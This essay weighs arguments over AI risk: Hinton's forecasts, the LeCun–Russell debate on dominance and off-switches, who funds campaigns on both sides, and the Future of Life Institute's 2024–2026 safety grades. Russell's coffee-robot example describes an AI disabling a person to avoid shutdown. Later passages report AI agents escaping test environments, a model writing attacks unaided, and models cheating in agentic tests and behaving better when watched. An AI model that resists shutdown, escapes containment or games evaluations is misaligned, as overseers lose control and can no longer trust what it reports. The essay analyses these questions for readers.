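Jensen Huang of Nvidia was also attacking a person when he said in September that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, but people can test that claim. Hinton replied in *The Guardian* that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Constantin reports that Hinton also said people had dismissed as science fiction, a few years ago, the idea of rogue AI agents learning to talk to each other, and added, "And it's all happened".

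The reply is valid but limited. If Hinton puts the chance of extinction over the coming decades at 10 to 20 per cent, the world's survival until 2026 does not make him wrong. For the same reason, the estimate can't yet count in his favour, so people deciding how far to trust it have to look at his other forecasts.

The best known of these dates from 2016, when Hinton told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Nine years later, American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts and were still short of radiologists. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

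Hinton was an authority on whether neural networks would learn to read scans, and by 2025 they could match specialists at some narrow tasks. But his advice to stop training radiologists also depended on how hospitals work, which he knew less about. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for mistakes, and doctors may order more scans when they become cheaper to read. If medical schools had followed his advice, the shortage of radiologists would have been worse.

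The same division applies to Hinton's current warnings. His expertise bears directly on whether a trained network might learn to deceive the people who run it, but much less on whether Altman is trustworthy, whether Britain should buy American software or how many jobs will disappear.

Huang's "all" is still too strong. Hinton was right to insist for decades that neural networks would work, when most of his colleagues had given up on them. He has also underestimated AI. Until about 2023 he thought AI more capable than people was 30 to 50 years away, and then he cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years. One famous mistake about hospitals isn't enough to show that he exaggerates what AI will do. Huang himself sells chips to most of the labs that Hinton wants to slow down.

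### LeCun's dissent

Yann LeCun has made a far more detailed case against the warnings than Huang has. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people wrongly assume that anything intelligent will want to dominate. Humans want power because they evolved as social animals competing for rank and mates. Machines do not evolve that way, so they will have no such drive unless somebody builds it in.

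Stuart Russell replied that no such drive is necessary. In his example, a robot cares only about fetching coffee, which is worth 1 to it, and a person will switch it off on the way with probability *p*. The robot can first press a button that disables the person. If it does, it gets 1 for certain. If it doesn't, it can expect only 1 − *p*. It will press the button however small *p* is, because it can't fetch coffee once it's switched off.

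LeCun's answer was that nobody clever enough to build such a machine would be foolish enough to give it that goal without safeguards. In the example, a safeguard could be a penalty, *c*, for harming people. The robot then presses the button only if

*p* > *c*

and engineers who set *c* high enough have nothing to fear. LeCun compares this to aviation, where engineers made jet engines reliable by building them and improving them, not by solving every problem in advance.

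Both men accept the arithmetic, so their disagreement is about engineers and companies. LeCun expects builders to include a large enough *c* and to get it right, while Russell thinks they do not know how to specify everything that people care about. The break-outs of 2026 count against LeCun, because OpenAI and Anthropic are among the most capable builders in the world and their agents still got out of the test environments. LeCun could fairly answer that nobody died and that the companies then tightened their safeguards, which is how aviation improved.

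LeCun also thinks that today's language models are too limited to be worth fearing. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the errors are independent and permanent, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 1 per cent chance of introducing an error, a 500-token answer has less than a 1 per cent chance of being correct. LeCun concludes that such models cannot reason reliably over long stretches. In 2024 he said researchers did not have even a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat.

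This argument has held up less well than the one about dominance. It fails if a model can notice and correct its mistakes. If the model corrects 19 errors in 20, the effective error rate falls to 0.05 per cent, and the chance that a 500-token answer is correct rises to about 78 per cent. The Future of Life Institute recounts that by 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could find thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers and write working attacks without human guidance. A system can cause serious harm even if a house cat is still better at moving around a room, which is closer to what LeCun means by intelligence.

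LeCun's political objection is that fear of AI leads to rules only the largest companies can meet, leaving a few of them in control of what everyone reads and learns. Someone who accepts all of Hinton's fears could share this objection, because it does not depend on how capable the models are. In 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of lobbying for such rules, and told Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition.

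Personal loyalty does not explain which side these scientists take. LeCun did his postdoctoral research under Hinton and worked with Bengio for years, but he disagrees with both.

### Who gains from which opinion

Almost everyone in this argument has an interest in it. In his letter, Bengio advises researchers to resign, but he is also recruiting: he writes that LawZero and similar groups lack time "and people like you". He adds that LawZero has "a plan to secure billions more". LawZero has no shareholders, but Bengio founded it and wants it to succeed, an interest that is at least visible in the letter.

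Hinton was an early investor in Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses. Stricter AI rules could hurt Cohere, or help it if they applied only to its larger rivals. LeCun's company develops an alternative to language models, and investors will value the company more highly if they believe language models are a dead end.

The critics' opponents focus on who funds the campaigns. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes how the researcher Parker Thayer examined who spread Jacob Coxon's resignation post in its first minutes. Thayer found accounts belonging to people who warn of extinction, and linked them to Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, partly financed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Both men have invested in Anthropic. Thayer called the post the start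 of a well-funded public relations operation to regulate AI "into oblivion", and Musk, who owns a competitor of Anthropic, called it a "psy op".

The investments are real, and readers should know about them. But if the theory is right, Anthropic's investors promoted an attack on Anthropic two months before it sold shares to the public. They might have done so if they expected regulation to shut out smaller competitors, but regulation that wiped out the AI industry would wipe out their investment too. Moskovitz and Tallinn say they invested to steer the company. People who already feared extinction also had an obvious reason to repost a warning about it, whoever funded them.

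Opponents of AI regulation have also raised large sums. One such group, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October 2026 the group was reporting no new donations for the latest quarter, while groups campaigning for AI safety had become a major source of election money.

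### Ten thousand posts about the critics

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was attacking the people who warn about AI. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of argument. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", attacking the evaluator METR, and arguing that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary.

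All nine arguments had circulated for a long time but became much more frequent straight after Coxon's resignation. Johnston attributes much of the increase to overlapping groups of accounts connected to the White House, the AI industry and political organisations working for it, including Leading the Future and Andreessen Horowitz. But some of the busiest accounts belonged to commentators with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who regarded talk of danger as the industry's own publicity.

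Johnston is a campaigner who runs the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. It organised the August 2025 letter that asked OpenAI seven questions, and OpenAI later subpoenaed the group during its lawsuit with Musk. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread their message about AI risk and deserve scepticism, but he complains that the same is true of their accusers.

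His method cannot show how much of the backlash came from the industry. He searched for accounts that promoted the attacks and then examined their connections, so thousands of small accounts with no connections could have posted more in total without appearing in his sample. The timing does not prove coordination either. When a post reaches 173 million views, people who disagree with it will answer in the same week even if nobody organises them.

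Thayer's argument has the same weakness. Both men noticed that like-minded accounts had posted at about the same time, found that some of them shared funders, and inferred a campaign. Johnston's evidence is better because he collected far more of it and reported cases that did not fit. A stronger study would draw a random sample of all posts about Coxon, for and against, and have people who did not know the study's purpose record each author's ties to industry or to safety funders. It could then compare the two sides.

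Neither study helps determine whether Coxon was right. METR's methods might be poor even if the industry had paid for every hostile post, and Anthropic might be cutting corners even if Moskovitz had paid for every friendly one.

### The AI Safety Index

Critics' motives matter less when several experts judge every company on the same published list of questions. The Future of Life Institute has organized such reviews since 2024. For its Summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, ranging from how a company tests for dangerous capabilities to whether it protects whistleblowers.

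The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public documents and press reports, and sent each company 35 questions. Reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about, judging it against a fixed standard instead of its rivals. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

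The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) used much the same method, so their results can be compared with the latest ones.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
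| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

In the first edition, in 2024, Meta had received an F and xAI a D−, as United Nations University's *AI safety alert* recounts.

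Small changes in the table mean very little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03 and crossed the boundary at 2.3. Between the last two editions, two reviewers left the panel, one joined, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military work. If four people grade each area and a newcomer is one full grade stricter than the person they replace, every company loses 0.25. Apart from xAI and DeepSeek, no company's score moved by that much between the two editions. Nothing DeepSeek is known to have done easily explains why its score rose and fell within a year.

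Few companies have answered the grades in any detail. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models, because customers of those companies decide which safety controls to add (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It also objected to "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else", as LeCun does. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, when reporters asked xAI about the Winter 2025 grades, it sent what looked like an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies".

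### Disclosure or conduct

Tegmark says the index works. He told Axios that it was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half of the companies now answered the questions, whereas hardly any had wanted to at first. He had given an example in December 2025, when he said that Google had become more open about its whistleblowing policy (Kulp, 2025, *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*).

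The number of companies replying had stopped increasing, with five of eight answering in Winter 2025 and five of nine in Summer 2026. Meta answered for the first time in that period, but xAI stopped answering. Google's example is also a disclosure, and employees may find it easier to report a danger once the policy is public. However, the Future of Life Institute notes that DeepMind still faced complaints of retaliation.

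Meta improved in a similar way. Between the last two editions, its grade for sharing information rose from D− to D+ and its grade for its safety framework rose from D+ to C−, after it published a fuller framework and answered the questions. Over the same months its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D−, and it kept its F for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people. European and American compliance deadlines were approaching, as the institute itself points out, so Meta might have published the framework even without the index.

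The companies' promises to pause development are a harder test, because keeping them could be very expensive. While the panel was grading the companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their models came close to certain dangers. For example, Sabina Nong, who led the institute's research, told Krishan (2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*) that Anthropic would now consider a pause only if its competitors did the same.

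Anthropic's overall score in the index fell by only 0.01 after this retreat. One reviewer wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−. The reviewers may have thought the new document was better in other ways, since they praised its detail and its provisions for outside review. A company that looks only at its grade would conclude that it can withdraw its most demanding promise without being marked down, as long as it describes the remaining ones thoroughly.

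The scoring also makes disclosure an efficient way for a company to raise its overall grade. The six areas count equally, so raising the grade for sharing information from D to B adds a third of a point overall, and a company can do much of that by publishing documents it already has. Raising the grade for existential safety from D to C might take years of research and adds half as much. Companies have mostly made the easier improvements, as the cost formula would predict.

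Companies' disclosures about their models may not last. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that openness, which Stanford researchers have tracked in a separate index, improved in 2024 and then declined in 2025.

### What a panel can and cannot correct

The index avoids several of the faults of Hinton's used-car remark. The institute publishes its indicators and evidence, applies the same indicators to every company, and lets companies submit facts beforehand. Averaging the reviewers' grades reduces the effect of any one reviewer's friendships. The grades also concern institutions, so the recommendation that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group will apply to whoever succeeds Altman.

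The Future of Life Institute, which chooses the index's reviewers, also published the pause letter and the call for a ban on superintelligence. It says in a two-page summary that the index is meant to create "reputational pressure". Tegmark wants binding standards for everyone, and low grades help him argue for them. Musk was an early supporter of the institute, but the panel gave xAI a failing grade, which suggests that his support did not earn him favourable treatment.

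The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, by which it seems to mean financial ones. Russell signed its pause letter. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger founded another advocacy group, Evitable. Axios notes that several panelists share serious concerns about advanced AI, and nobody on the panel is known for holding LeCun's view. Individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot see whether the more worried reviewers graded differently.

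One indicator records whether a company has endorsed the institute's call for a ban on superintelligence, and another records whether it answered the institute's questions. They have little effect on the score because they are two of ten indicators in one of six areas. Z.ai's chief executive signed the call, and the company still got a D in that area. But a company is entitled to object to the institute grading it on whether it supports the institute's own campaign, and the institute could remove both indicators without losing any information about safety.

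The institute's fears do not seem to determine the ranking. If a sceptic who thinks the danger is imaginary ignored the grades for existential safety, Anthropic's score would rise to about 2.9 and Mistral would still fail. The order would stay the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are almost level, might swap places. LeCun would probably object to other indicators too, but a reader who does not share Russell's fears can still accept that Anthropic discloses more than Mistral does.

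Panels of this kind cannot correct for what companies hide. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. Its grades are only as reliable as those reports, so Hinton's question about whether these executives are honest still matters.

Testing the models directly avoids some of this dependence. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December to compare how models behave as agents. The tracker reports how often each model cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, which reverses the order of the two companies in the index. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and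 its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, a difference that a single grade for Google would hide.

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and testing a finished model cannot show whether managers would delay a release. Such tests can also still involve conflicts of interest. Zico Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's model scored best. The figures may well be right, and other researchers could check them by repeating the tests, whereas nobody can check a panel's confidential grades that way.

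The labs agreed to hire auditors by the end of December, and these auditors may see internal records that neither Gray Swan nor the panel can. But each lab hires its own auditor, who has a reason to keep the client happy. The institute's reviewers are volunteers and lose nothing by giving a company an F.
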